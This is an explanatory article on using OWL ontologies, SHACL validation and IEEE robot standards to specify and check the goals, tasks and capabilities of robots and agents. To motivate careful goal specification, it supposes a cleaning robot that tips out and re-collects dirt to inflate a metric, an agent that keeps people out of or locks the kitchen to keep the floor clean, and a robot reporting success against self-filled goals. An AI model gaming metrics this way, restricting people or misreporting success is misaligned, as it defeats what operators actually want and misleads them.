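# Machine-readable ontologies for specifying the rules and goals of software agents and robots

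## What an ontology is and how agents use one

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a domain. It lists the kinds of things in the domain and the relations between them, and includes logical statements, called axioms, that limit how its terms may be interpreted. Engineers have written ontologies for medicine, power plants, product catalogues and robots. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed it for the narrower question of what a program can represent. Ontologies appeal to people who build or supervise agents because a program called a reasoner can derive what follows from an ontology and detect contradictions in it. If an agent's goals and duties are written in this form, a machine can check some things about them before the agent acts.

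An ontology is usually defined as a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualisation. *A Review and Comparison of Ontology-based Approaches to Robot Autonomy* (Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues) traces the core of this definition to the computer scientist Tom Gruber in 1993; later writers added "formal" and "shared". A conceptualisation is a simplified model of part of the world. "Explicit" means that the concepts and the constraints on using them are written down. "Formal" means that a machine can process the result, which excludes ordinary prose, and "shared" means that a group accepts it.

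Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, objects that this definition explains little, because "conceptualization" is less clear than the word it is supposed to define. He singles out one serious attempt to fix the problem, by Nicola Guarino. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues summarize the mature version of Guarino's account, in which a conceptualization has three parts: a set of entities, a set of possible worlds (ways in which those entities could be arranged), and a set of relations that fix which entities have which properties in each world. The models of a logical theory are the arrangements in which all its formulas are true. An ontology is then a theory whose models match the intended arrangements as closely as its developers can manage. Each axiom they add rules out some arrangements they did not intend.

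The requirement that the conceptualisation be "shared" raises a separate problem. Neuhaus imagines a phone manufacturer whose designers, assembly planners and recycling specialists write one ontology together. The finished document contains more than any one of them knows, so it cannot specify a conceptualisation that they all hold. His own definition is less elegant but fits what engineers exchange. It treats an ontology as a document with a vocabulary, annotations (labels, comments, definitions in plain language) and a logical theory, which together let a competent user work out the intended meaning.

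An ontology is easy to confuse with a taxonomy, a database schema, a plan or a program. A taxonomy of kitchenware only classifies things, for example by placing mugs under vessels. An ontology is more than a classification, as Olszewska, Carbonera and colleagues point out in *Ontology for Autonomous Robotics*. It also has relations such as "contains" and "holds", with axioms about them. A database schema fixes the form in which an application stores its records. The two can be closely related, since an ontology can serve as the model for a database, one of several uses that Bayat, Bermejo-Alonso and colleagues list in *Requirements for Building an Ontology for Autonomous Robots*. A plan is a set of actions for one occasion, usually in order, such as fetching a mug, filling it and carrying it to the table. An ontology supplies the terms "fetch" and "mug" but doesn't specify what to do next.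 A program is a set of instructions that a computer executes.

Robotics uses ontologies largely to keep knowledge separate from the program. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues want to avoid needing a different control program for every combination of task, robot and environment, so they store small, widely applicable pieces of knowledge outside the program, such as "grasp objects by their handles" or "hold filled containers upright". When the robot has to pick something up, the control program queries a reasoning component, which collects the pieces that apply and combines them into a proposed grasp. A second robot can reuse the piece about handles only if "grasp", "object" and "handle" mean the same thing in both robots' software, and the ontology defines those meanings.

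### A small kitchen ontology

The simplest building block is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a predicate and an object. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), stores data in this form. Here are four triples about a kitchen:

```
mug1      type       Mug
mug1      contains   coffee1
coffee1   type       HotLiquid
robotA    holds      mug1
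```

The names mug1, coffee1 and robotA stand for individuals, meaning particular things. Mug and HotLiquid are classes, and "contains" and "holds" are relations. Three axioms turn this list of facts into something a reasoner can work with:

- Every mug is a vessel: Mug ⊑ Vessel.
- Every vessel that contains some hot liquid is a hot vessel: Vessel ⊓ ∃contains.HotLiquid ⊑ HotVessel.
- Nothing is both a hot vessel and child-safe: HotVessel ⊓ ChildSafe ⊑ ⊥.

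The symbols belong to description logic, the family of logics behind the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is W3C's standard for writing ontologies. The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "some", and ⊥ is the class with no members.

None of the four triples contains the word "vessel", but a reasoner derives that mug1 is a vessel from the fact that mug1 is a mug and the axiom that every mug is a vessel. The triples also record that mug1 contains coffee1 and that coffee1 is a hot liquid, so mug1 meets the condition for a hot vessel. A robot's control program can use this new conclusion, for instance to choose a slower arm movement.

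Suppose somebody labels the mug as suitable for children by adding the triple "mug1 type ChildSafe". The reasoner has already derived that mug1 is a hot vessel, and nothing may be both, so it reports that the ontology is inconsistent. It cannot determine which statement to remove. The coffee may have gone cold since the last update, the label may be a mistake, or the axiom may be too strict. Until somebody decides, the reasoner's other answers are worthless, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

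A reasoner compares statements with one another and cannot check them against the kitchen. Neuhaus gives the example of an axiom that makes the classes Dog and GermanShepherd disjoint, meaning that no dog is a German shepherd. The axiom is false but consistent. In one version of the example, a comment beside the axiom describes the German shepherd as a popular breed of dog. A human reader notices the contradiction, but an OWL reasoner does not detect it because comments lie outside the logical theory. The reasoner would flag a problem if the ontology also contained an axiom that every German shepherd is a dog, since the class GermanShepherd could then have no members. A reasoner can therefore catch more errors when developers express more of what they know as axioms, but it still misses errors that are consistent across those axioms.

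### Missing facts and the open world

Suppose the kitchen has another mug, and the only triple about it is "mug2 type Mug". The axioms don't imply either that mug2 is a hot vessel or that it isn't. Its status is unknown because OWL works under the open-world assumption, under which a fact that nobody has stated is unknown rather than false.

Even a report that mug2 is empty would not settle whether it is a hot vessel, because the axiom makes hot contents sufficient for being a hot vessel but not necessary. The mug might be hot from the dishwasher. The answer would be "no" only if the ontology defined hot vessels as exactly those vessels that contain hot liquid, and the data included the fact that mug2 contains none.

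An ordinary database works under the closed-world assumption instead. A query for hot vessels returns the rows on record, and the application treats every other vessel as not hot. This is reasonable for a payroll, where the company controls the list of employees. It is risky for a robot that has seen only half of a kitchen, and the risk depends on the rule. Suppose the robot may hand a vessel to a child unless the vessel is hot. Under the closed-world assumption, it may hand over any vessel with no record of being hot, even if it has never checked the vessel's temperature. Treating the temperature as unknown makes the gap visible, and the designers must then choose what the robot does about it.

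Closed-world checks are still useful on the data that an agent receives. W3C's Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) supports them by validating RDF data against conditions called shapes. OWL and SHACL treat a rule such as "every mug has a temperature reading" differently when the data contains no reading for mug2. If the rule is an OWL axiom, the reasoner reports no error and infers that mug2 has a reading that nobody has recorded. If the rule is a SHACL shape with a minimum count of one, the validator counts the readings, finds none, and reports a violation. When a shape is closed, the validator also reports every property that the shape does not list.

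The newest text, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core*, is a working draft dated 3 August 2026; the 2017 W3C Recommendation is still in force. The draft does not require validators to carry out full inference. Validators do follow subclass links, so in the kitchen example a validator checks mug1 against a shape for all vessels as long as the data include the link from Mug to Vessel. It does not check mug1 against a shape for hot vessels, because only a reasoner would have placed mug1 in that class. The draft allows a reasoner to write its conclusions into the data before the validator checks the enlarged set. An engineer who wants both derived facts and complete records therefore needs to run a reasoner first and then a validator.

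### From DAML to OWL 2, and the cost of reasoning

OWL grew out of research on making web pages readable by programs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began work on the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) in 2000. In 2001, a joint US and European committee merged DAML with OIL, a European language. W3C based OWL on the merged language and made OWL a standard in February 2004. OWL 2, a more expressive revision, followed in October 2009.

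The more an ontology language can express, the longer a reasoner may need to work out the consequences, and past a certain point no procedure can guarantee an answer. A language is decidable if some method can always determine whether a given statement follows from a theory written in it. First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is not decidable, and neither is OWL Full, the unrestricted form of OWL. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that ontologies in these languages are unsuitable for queries while a robot is running, since a query might never finish. OWL 2 DL, where DL stands for description logic, stays decidable by restricting what an author can write. For example, an author may not limit the number of things linked by a transitive relation such as "is part of".

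Reasoning in OWL 2 DL is decidable but can be slow. Checking an ontology for consistency is N2EXPTIME-complete, so the known methods can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential of the ontology's size. This is the worst case, and reasoners such as HermiT and Pellet handle many real ontologies well. But a robot holding a mug needs a reliable limit on how long reasoning will take, and W3C defined three restricted profiles of OWL 2 with better worst-case bounds.

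| Language | What the author gives up | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 Full | Nothing | Undecidable |
| OWL 2 DL | Some combinations of features, such as counting over transitive relations | N2EXPTIME-complete for consistency |
| OWL 2 EL | "Or", "not", "only" and counting in class descriptions | Polynomial time for consistency and classification |
| OWL 2 RL | Axioms that a rule engine cannot run | Polynomial time for consistency and classification |
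| OWL 2 QL | Axioms that a system cannot rewrite into database queries | Logarithmic space for queries, measured in the size of the data |

All three kitchen axioms fit the EL profile. An axiom stating that a robot's gripper holds at most one object does not, because EL does not allow limits on the number of objects. Even ordinary rules can therefore fall outside a profile, so an author who moves to one that needs less computation has to check which rules it cannot express.

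In every version of OWL, a relation also links exactly two things, which limits how behaviour can be described. For example, "RobotA handed mug1 to the child at noon" involves a robot, a mug, a child and a time. The standard workaround is to treat the handover as an individual and link it to each of these four with a separate triple. Ontology developers who do this need a class for events and must agree on what an event is.

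### Upper ontologies and the IEEE robot standards

An upper ontology supplies very general classes, such as object, event, quality and part, so that people writing narrower ontologies don't have to define them again. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues use a scheme with three levels below it: reference ontologies for a whole discipline, domain ontologies for a smaller area such as manufacturing, and application ontologies for a single system. Two upper ontologies appear often in robotics. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) divides everything into physical and abstract entities, and divides the physical ones into objects and processes. The Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) has a similar division between endurants, such as a mug, which are wholly present whenever they exist, and perdurants, such as a handover, which unfold over time.

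SUMO also distinguishes a proposition from the thing that carries it. Olszewska and colleagues give the example of the sentence "the book is on the table" and its Portuguese translation, which are two physical inscriptions of the same proposition. Engineers can use this distinction to separate a robot's design from the files that document it.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) built its robot vocabulary on SUMO. IEEE (2015) published it in April 2015 as standard 1872-2015, which centres on the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation (CORA). Bayat and colleagues describe three main classes in CORA. A robot is a device that can act on its own or under another agent's control, a robot group is a set of robots organised around at least one common goal, and a robotic system combines robots with a supporting environment. Three companion ontologies cover general notions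 such as design and interaction (CORAX), the roles of a robot's parts (RPARTS), and position and orientation (POS).

CORA gives no sufficient conditions for being a robot, because it was meant to include as many machines as possible. A reasoner using CORA alone therefore cannot recognise a robot from its properties; somebody has to state that it is one. Bayat and colleagues, who come from the IEEE effort, also concede that the 2015 ontologies are too broad to use directly in a working system, and they expect engineers to extend them for each field.

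The core standard, 1872-2015, has been "Inactive-Reserved" since 26 March 2026, a status IEEE assigns administratively to standards that have gone ten years without revision. In September 2025 IEEE approved project P1872 to produce a revision that will supersede the 2015 text. The autonomous robotics ontology 1872.2-2021, which IEEE (2022) published in May 2022 as an extension of 1872-2015, remains active, as does 1872.1-2024, an ontology for representing robot tasks from IEEE (2024). An engineer who adopts 1872.2 today therefore relies on a core standard that is inactive and due to be replaced. Other work in this family defines goals and tasks, and a separate standard, IEEE 7007, covers ethical norms for robots.

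### Three kinds of agent

Olszewska and colleagues quote SUMO's definition of an agent as any person or thing that can act independently and so change its surroundings. A multi-agent system is a set of agents in a shared environment, where the result of one agent's action depends partly on what the others do. Two robots that share a kitchen form such a system, and so do several programs that bid for the same delivery job. The agents may differ greatly in what produces their behaviour, and this determines where an ontology can influence it.

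In a hand-programmed agent, people write the rules that map situations to actions. The code can query a reasoner at each step, so editing an axiom changes the agent's behaviour straight away, as long as the code acts on the answer.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy instead, a function from observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy's numerical parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No parameter corresponds to the axiom about hot vessels. Designers can use the ontology to compute the reward, which influences what the policy learns during training, or they can place a filter between the policy and the motors that checks each movement and blocks forbidden ones, whatever the policy has learned.

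A language-model agent is built around a neural network trained on large amounts of text and often refined by reinforcement learning. It receives instructions in ordinary language and produces text, some of which other software executes as commands. Developers can paste an ontology into the model's input, but the model processes it like any other text, so the output may not follow it. They can also translate the proposed commands into triples and run a reasoner or validator over them before execution, though this check can be no more reliable than the translation. A reasoner uses only the ontology's logical structure, while a language model also draws on the ordinary meaning of its names. If developers rename HotVessel to P throughout, a reasoner derives the same conclusions, but a language model loses the clearest cue that the contents might burn someone.

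## Goals and tasks

Someone has to write down an agent's goals before a machine can check them, and roboticists use the word "goal" for several different things. Olszewska and colleagues, members of the IEEE study group on autonomous robotics, tried to clarify this usage before building their ontology, and their definitions of four words covered twelve senses in total.

| Word | Senses |
|---|---|
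| Behaviour | A specific action of the robot, intended or not; the robot's actions in general; a property of those actions; a self-contained set of actions for one task, such as an "avoid" behaviour |
| Function | What a component is supposed to do, such as clean floors; a software routine that returns a value; a mathematical relationship |
| Goal | The end state or continuing state that the operator wants; a subsidiary aim within a larger problem; a metric for evaluating a behaviour |
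| Task | The goal as the robot interprets it; a behaviour at a higher or lower level than the one under discussion |

The most useful distinction is between "goal" and "task" in their first senses, where the goal is what the operator wants and the task is how the robot interprets it. Suppose the operator wants a clean kitchen floor, and the robot interprets this as vacuuming every tile it can reach. If one tile has dried milk on it, the robot can complete its task without meeting the operator's goal. Olszewska and colleagues remark that there are as many ways of dividing a goal into tasks as there are robots and designers, so two robots with the same goal may fail to meet it in different ways.

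A subsidiary aim is a goal that a designer assigns to one part of the job. If the overall goal is to survey a region, the survey behaviour's goal may be to follow a list of waypoints, and a lower behaviour's goal may be to reach the next one. If the list is incomplete, the robot can reach every waypoint and still miss part of the region.

The group gives "The goal is to collect 10 blocks" as its example of a metric. Anyone can check this by counting, which is not true of "survey the region". But a count may only be a proxy for what the operator wants, such as a floor that nobody will trip on.

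The group also concedes that people often use "task" for both the goal and the behaviour, and describe the two in the same words. This makes robot logs ambiguous, because an entry such as "clean floor: done" could mean that the floor is clean or that the cleaning routine has finished. "Task" has a third meaning in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning software uses. As Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe it, a PDDL task consists of an initial state, a goal state and the ways in which actions can change the state.

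### What the published standard kept

The definitions changed during the development of IEEE 1872.2-2021. IEEE SA's *Standard for Autonomous Robotics (AuR) Ontology* (2021), a set of working-group slides from October 2018, shows the old definitions of behaviour and function beside new drafts. One draft defines behaviour as a property that makes an agent perform certain types of action in certain types of situation. According to a note underneath, three people thought this sounded more like a definition of function. The slides also define capability and action, but not goal or task.

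The published standard keeps both behaviour and function but defines them more narrowly. In *IEEE Standard for Autonomous Robotics Ontology*, Gonçalves, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe "manifested behaviour" as how an object's qualities and its relationships with other participants change during an event. In their example, a mobile robot fetches a cup from a shelf for a robot arm that makes coffee. The mobile robot's manifested behaviour includes its change of location and when it touches, carries and releases the cup. The standard separates this behaviour from the function the robot performs through it, so that engineers can compare what a robot is supposed to do with what it does.

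Goal and task are not among the concepts that Gonçalves and colleagues highlight. They are also absent from the description of a third-party OWL version of the IEEE standard, which lists functions, their execution, interactions and the environment. Both sources are summaries, so the standard may still contain the words. But it seems to use functions to represent what ought to happen, and a function is a poor substitute for a goal. A floor-cleaning robot has the function of cleaning floors even on a day when its operator wants it to stay in its dock because a baby is asleep. If it cleaned that day, comparing its behaviour with its function would not reveal the mistake.

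A separate standard, 1872.1-2024, covers tasks. According to *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024), the subgroup responsible for it aimed to cover the whole decomposition of tasks, from a goal down to its subgoals. A practical guide to the standard is still in preparation, and IEEE RAS's *Industry Activities* page lists its projected completion date as December 2026.

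### Reaching a state and keeping it

The IEEE group's phrase "end (or continuing) state" covers two kinds of goal that need different checks. An agent meets an achievement goal by bringing about a state, and can then drop the goal. A maintenance goal is a condition the agent has to preserve, so it stays in force after it is first met. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a thermostat, whose maintenance goal is to keep the temperature within an acceptable range.

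Let q be a condition such as "the floor is clean", and let a trajectory be a record of how the state of the world changes over a period of time. An achievement goal requires q to hold at some moment in the trajectory, or at its last moment if the goal concerns the end state. A strict maintenance goal requires q to hold at every moment, so it fails if the floor is dirty at any point, even if the floor is cleaned later.

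*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) models planning with uncertain outcomes as a game between a player who helps the plan and one who hinders it. With a strict maintenance goal, if the hindering player can break the condition to be maintained, they will break it as soon as they get control. It therefore makes no difference whether the helpful player gets another turn.

In a house where people eat, a robot often cannot meet a strict maintenance goal such as keeping the floor clean at all times. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes a less strict version, the reactive maintenance goal, which the agent must restore whenever something violates it. For example, a robot with a reactive goal for its fuel level refuels after the level drops below a threshold. An agent with a proactive maintenance goal tries to prevent violations. To keep a floor clean, it might put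 a tray under the toaster or keep people out of the kitchen. Keeping people out satisfies the goal equally well, which is one reason operators also need rules about what an agent may do.

### Goals, rewards and instructions

A goal written as a description of a state is either met or not met in each state, while a reward function assigns a number to each step. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) combines the two by defining a goal as a pair ⟨r, v⟩, where r is a set of conditions and v is a positive whole number, the value of achieving them. For example, a running hospital requires medics, water and medicines and is worth 25, and a camp for survivors requires a secured area and a shelter and is worth 18.

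Suppose an agent has time either to supply the hospital with water and medicines or to finish the camp. The pairs assign no value to a hospital without medics, so the agent should finish the camp. But suppose the designer, to give the agent earlier feedback in training, rewards it with 10 for each hospital condition and keeps the 18 for the camp. Water and medicines now earn 20, so the agent learns to supply the hospital and leave the camp unfinished, even though the hospital has no medics. The designer may still have had the original goal in mind, but the rewards no longer represent it.

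With rewards, successes can also outweigh failures. If a cleaning robot earns one point for every minute the floor is clean, it can score 950 out of a possible 960 over sixteen hours, even though it has failed a strict maintenance goal, which requires the floor to be clean the whole time. The reward function does not include a threshold for success, so somebody has to add one.

Natural-language instructions usually don't fully specify the intended end state. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) gives the examples "set the table" and "load the dishwasher", where the person making the request still has definite expectations about the result. CRAM, the paper's control software for household robots, fills the gaps from stored knowledge, for instance that tableware should be clean when it goes on the table. This is a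 sensible way to get a table set, but it means that the robot supplies part of the specification. If the robot then judges its success against the completed specification, it may report success when the operator wanted something else.

### How SOMA separates a task from an event

An ontology needs a way to describe a state without asserting that it holds. The triple "floor1 type CleanFloor" asserts that the floor is clean, so it cannot also be used to record that somebody wants the floor to be clean. GOAL, the programming language in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, deals with this by keeping an agent's beliefs and goals in separate sets. An agent may have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, even if it cannot achieve both at once. The same two statements would contradict each other if they were beliefs about where the agent is now.

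*Foundations of the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA) for Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, 2021) describes an OWL ontology built on a version of DOLCE, an upper ontology that separates objects from events. SOMA has a physical branch for objects and events, and a social branch for the concepts and descriptions that people apply to them. A hammer belongs to the physical branch as a tool. Doorstop and paperweight are roles in the social branch, so using the hammer as either one does not change what kind of object it is.

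SOMA treats actions in the same way. Beßler and colleagues imagine a robot that carries a plate towards a table and drops it halfway. The robot may have failed to deliver the plate, or it may have successfully dropped it as part of a material test. An observer who doesn't know the robot's instructions cannot reliably tell which. SOMA therefore has no taxonomy of action events. It has a taxonomy of tasks, and a separate link from a task to the event that it classifies:

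```
drop1        type        Action
transport1   type        Task
transport1   classifies  drop1
```

If the robot turns out to have been running a material test, an engineer replaces the last triple and leaves the record of the event unchanged.

A goal in SOMA is a description of a desired situation, and the robot achieves it only if the situation after the execution satisfies the description. When a robot delivers a plate to a table, the description is "the plate is on the table", and a broken plate on the floor does not satisfy it. Because the goal is described separately from the execution, this can be recorded as a failed delivery. If an ontology instead defined a delivery as an event that ends with the plate on the table, an attempt in which the robot dropped the plate would not count as a delivery, so it could not be recorded as a failed one.

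SOMA also separates states from processes, which helps with maintenance goals. Every slice of a state is a state of the same type. For example, if a floor is clean from noon until one, it is clean during each minute of that hour. A process such as pouring has different phases, so a checker has to look at how they follow each other.

OWL can express only part of this. SOMA represents the steps of a plan as individuals in the data, because OWL axioms cannot state, for example, that the robot pours from the same container it tilts. An OWL reasoner therefore cannot recognise which plan a robot carried out. Beßler and colleagues use other programs for such reasoning, including one that works out the order of events from their start and end points. Even the right sequence of contacts may not show which plan the robot carried out. Pulling a drawer and holding it shut have opposite goals, but both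 begin with a gripper touching the drawer.

A more recent ontology links goals to results more explicitly. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's model of practical reasoning, in which an agent commits itself to some of its desires and forms plans to fulfil them. In the ontology, a plan addresses a goal and contains an ordered series of tasks. The plan's execution is a separate entity linked to the agent, the time and the resulting state of the world, so a single query can retrieve both the intended result and the actual one.

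### Testing "keep the kitchen floor clean"

The instruction "keep the kitchen floor clean" could mean several things. In this example, "clean" means that the floor has at most 1 gram of loose dirt on it, and the day runs from 06:00 to 22:00.

- **End state:** the floor is clean at 22:00.
- **Maintained state:** whenever the floor becomes dirty during the day, it is clean again within 15 minutes.
- **Metric:** the robot collects at least 200 grams of dirt during the day.

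The second version is deliberately reactive. A strict version would require the floor to be clean at every moment up to and including 22:00, so any behaviour that passed it would also pass the first test by leaving the floor clean at 22:00.

Suppose people drop 120 grams of crumbs during the day, the first 60 at breakfast, and consider three robots.

The evening cleaner stays in its dock until 21:30 and then cleans the whole floor. The prompt cleaner deals with every spill within 15 minutes. At 21:50 somebody drops 5 grams of cereal, and the robot clears it up at 22:03. The recycler leaves the breakfast crumbs until noon, then repeatedly collects them and tips them out until its counter reads 240 grams. It then tips them out once more and stops.

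| Behaviour | End state | Maintained state | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening cleaner | Pass | Fail: crumbs lie there all day | Fail: 120 g |
| Prompt cleaner | Fail: cereal on the floor at 22:00 | Pass | Fail: 115 g |
| Recycler | Fail: crumbs on the floor at 22:00 | Fail: crumbs lie there all morning | Pass: 240 g |

Most people would prefer the robot that cleans promptly, although it fails two of the three tests. The metric is the worst version, because a robot cannot pass it without cheating on a day when only 120 grams of dirt reach the floor. Requiring both the end state and the maintained state would come closer to what the operator wants, but it would still allow the robot to lock the kitchen door.

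### Making a goal checkable

The end-state and maintained versions needed a definition of "clean" before anyone could apply them. In OWL, an author could write:

CleanFloor ≡ Floor ⊓ ∃dirtInGrams.[≤ 1]

The sign ≡ means that the two sides have exactly the same members, so a reasoner can recognise a clean floor from a measurement. The reasoner could not do this if the sign were ⊑, just as it cannot recognise a robot from CORA alone. "Floor" needs a definition too, because the operator and the robot may differ on whether it includes the strip behind the fridge.

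The conditions also have to be observable. Beetz and colleagues judge success in the same terms as the goal, from observations of the world before, during and after the task. For the kitchen, that means measuring the dirt on the floor. The recycler passed because the metric was based on the amount of dirt entering the robot instead. If a camera covers only half the floor, the open-world assumption leaves the state of the whole floor unknown, and the designers have to decide whether an unknown result counts as a failure.

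The check also depends on how often readings are taken. If clean readings are never more than 15 minutes apart, the maintained version passes for the period they cover, even if spills occurred between readings. With hourly readings, a checker cannot determine whether the robot removed each spill in time.

Finally, the goal needs a time span. If the goal is for the floor to be clean at some point, with no deadline, no finite trajectory can show that the robot has failed, because it might still clean the floor later. If the goal is strict maintenance with no end, one dirty reading shows failure, but no finite trajectory can show success. Zuppiroli and colleagues' ontology permits such a goal, because it requires every time interval to have a start but not an end. An operator who wants the floor kept clean indefinitely can still get regular verdicts by dividing the goal into days. For the maintained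 version, each day's record has to continue until 22:15, because the robot has 15 minutes to deal with a spill at closing time.

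## Building a task from steps and capabilities

A precise definition of "clean floor" lets a machine check the result. To show which robot could clean the floor and what that robot should do first, an ontology also has to divide the task into actions small enough to compare with what each robot can do. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) presents OntoBOT, an ontology that does this for household robots. OntoBOT is written in OWL, takes most of its terms from existing ontologies such as SOMA, and adds only three classes and seven relations of its own.

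### From an activity down to an affordance

In OntoBOT, an activity executes a procedure, a procedure has steps, a step requires actions, and an action requires affordances. An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on both an object and an agent, such as a cup that this robot can grasp. One path through the breakfast example looks like this:

```
Prepare breakfast                  activity
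  Serve food                       procedure
    Serve milk                     step
      Pour milk into the bowl      action
        Pouring                    affordance
```

The relations nextStep and nextAction put the steps and actions in order. To serve milk, a robot grasps the milk, pours it into the bowl and puts it down. Whoever writes the graph supplies this order, since OntoBOT cannot work it out.

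The description of a robot starts with the programs it runs, which exchange messages. A message can trigger a capability, meaning something the robot can do with its own hardware and software, and a capability enables affordances. Affordances link the robot's description to the job's. For example, pouring milk requires the affordance Pouring, so a robot can do it only if one of its capabilities enables Pouring.

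The idea of affordances comes from the psychologist James Gibson. Martorana and colleagues criticize many robot ontologies for reducing an affordance to a label on the object, for example by recording that a drawer is openable. That label is not much use to a robot that cannot pull a handle. In OntoBOT, retrieving a spoon from the drawer requires both that the drawer offers Opening and that the robot has a capability that enables Opening.

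Their published queries test only part of this. The query that lists each object's affordances looks up the actions that act on the object and returns the affordances those actions require, which may differ from the ones the object has. If somebody mistakenly entered an action "pour the drawer", the query would return Pouring as an affordance of the drawer.

### Four robots in a kitchen

The case study has two activities, "prepare breakfast" and "reorganise the kitchen", and four robots. TIAGo and HSR are mobile robots with an arm, UR3 is a robotic arm, and Stretch is a mobile robot that Boston Dynamics sells mainly for logistics. One graph of 421 triples describes the activities, and another of 50 triples describes the robots. Martorana and colleagues wrote six test questions with robotics experts:

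1. Which objects and affordances does preparing breakfast involve?
2. In what order do its actions come?
3. Which capabilities does an activity require?
4. Which robot can carry out every action in an activity?
5. Can a given robot carry out both activities?
6. If not, what does it lack, and which steps fail as a result?

The questions were translated into SPARQL, W3C's query language for RDF data. The queries showed that breakfast requires six affordances: Grasping, Holding, Placing, Pouring, Opening and Closing. Reorganising the kitchen requires all of these except Pouring.

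The last three questions depend on one comparison. Let R(T) be the set of affordances that activity T requires and E(r) the set that robot r enables. Robot r can carry out T if R(T) ⊆ E(r), meaning that every required affordance is also an enabled one. Whatever is in R(T) but not in E(r) explains a failure. Applied to the parts of each activity, the comparison gives these results:

| Activity | Part | TIAGo | HSR | UR3 | Stretch |
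|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare breakfast | Retrieve tableware | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prepare breakfast | Retrieve food | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prepare breakfast | Serve food | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reorganise the kitchen | Put away food | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reorganise the kitchen | Load dishwasher | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only TIAGo can prepare breakfast, while both TIAGo and HSR can reorganise the kitchen. HSR's failure at breakfast follows from a short chain of facts:

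1. Preparing breakfast includes the procedure "Serve food", which includes the step "Serve milk".
2. That step includes the action "Pour milk into the bowl".
3. The action requires Pouring.
4. The robot graph lists no capability of HSR that enables Pouring.
5. HSR therefore cannot complete "Serve milk", so it cannot serve food or prepare breakfast.

An engineer can see from the table what would have to change, which is more useful than a bare "no". The table also suggests that the robots could work as a team, with HSR fetching the tableware and food and UR3 serving. But the six affordances don't include moving around the kitchen, so an arm bolted to a bench counts as able to serve food wherever the bowl is.

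These results are all about graphs, since Martorana and colleagues did not have any of the robots make breakfast. They show that the ontology can represent the questions and return answers consistent with the data, but not how often those answers would be right in a kitchen.

### Why the comparison needs a closed world

Martorana and colleagues could not run the whole comparison as a query because their Python query library did not support HAVING, the SPARQL clause they needed to require a complete match. They retrieved the two sets separately and compared them in Python, which they present as a technical workaround. With a library that supported HAVING, they could have run the comparison as a query over the listed facts, but an OWL reasoner still could not have derived the same verdicts from those facts alone.

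Under the open-world assumption, the missing link between HSR and Pouring leaves open whether HSR can pour. The positive result for TIAGo is also uncertain, because even if TIAGo enables all six listed affordances, breakfast might require a seventh that nobody has listed. Both results depend on the closed-world assumption that the lists are complete. An author could instead write OWL axioms stating that HSR enables only certain kinds of affordance and that Pouring is none of them. A reasoner could then derive that HSR cannot pour, but somebody would still have to make sure the axioms are true.

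Martorana and colleagues had little evidence that their list of HSR's capabilities was complete. They left out pouring because they knew of no report that HSR could do it, and the comparison then treated HSR as unable to pour. This kind of mistake leaves a capable robot idle. Omitting a task requirement is worse, because it lets through a robot that cannot do the job.

### A right verdict from a wrong fact

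Martorana and colleagues contradict themselves about what Stretch can do. In the case study, they describe it as able to grasp, hold and place objects, and report no evidence that it can open, close or pour. In the results, they describe it as able to grasp, open and close, and attribute its failures to its inability to hold.

Stretch fails every activity in the table whether it cannot hold objects at all or the case study is right. In the second case, it has the abilities listed for UR3 except pouring, so it fails wherever UR3 fails and also fails to serve food. The problem is therefore not visible in the row of failures, but someone who used the explanation to choose an upgrade might buy a better gripper for a robot that needs to learn to open drawers. HSR has a smaller gap of this kind, because the case study mentions that it can open drawers but not that it can close them, and both activities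 require closing.

No reasoner could have caught the contradiction, because one of the two descriptions was only in the prose of the paper.

### Deriving capabilities from parts

One way to reduce such errors is to stop entering capabilities by hand. Dussard, Sarthou and Clodic (2023), in *Ontological component-based modelling of robot capabilities for HRI*, have a reasoner infer them from a robot's components, for use in human-robot interaction (HRI). For example, their condition for being able to locate an object amounts to:

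ObjectLocalisation ≡ ∃hasComponent.Camera ⊓ ∃hasComponent.ObjectTrackerSystem

Anything with a camera and object-tracking software can locate objects. The relation hasComponent is transitive, so if the humanoid robot Pepper has an arm and the arm has a hand, Pepper has a hand. Pointing at something requires a hand and the ability to locate objects, so the reasoner infers that Pepper can point if it has both. The reasoner can also add capabilities from objects the robot picks up, such as driving screws when Pepper holds a screwdriver.

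A rule then matches capabilities to objects:

Agent(a) ∧ MoveObjectViaGrasping(m) ∧ hasCapability(a, m) ∧ Pickable(p) ⇒ hasGraspingAffordance(a, p)

If an agent has a grasping capability and an object is pickable, then the agent can grasp the object. This inference works in an open world because it needs only stated facts. A parts list is also easier to verify than a general claim that a robot can hold things.

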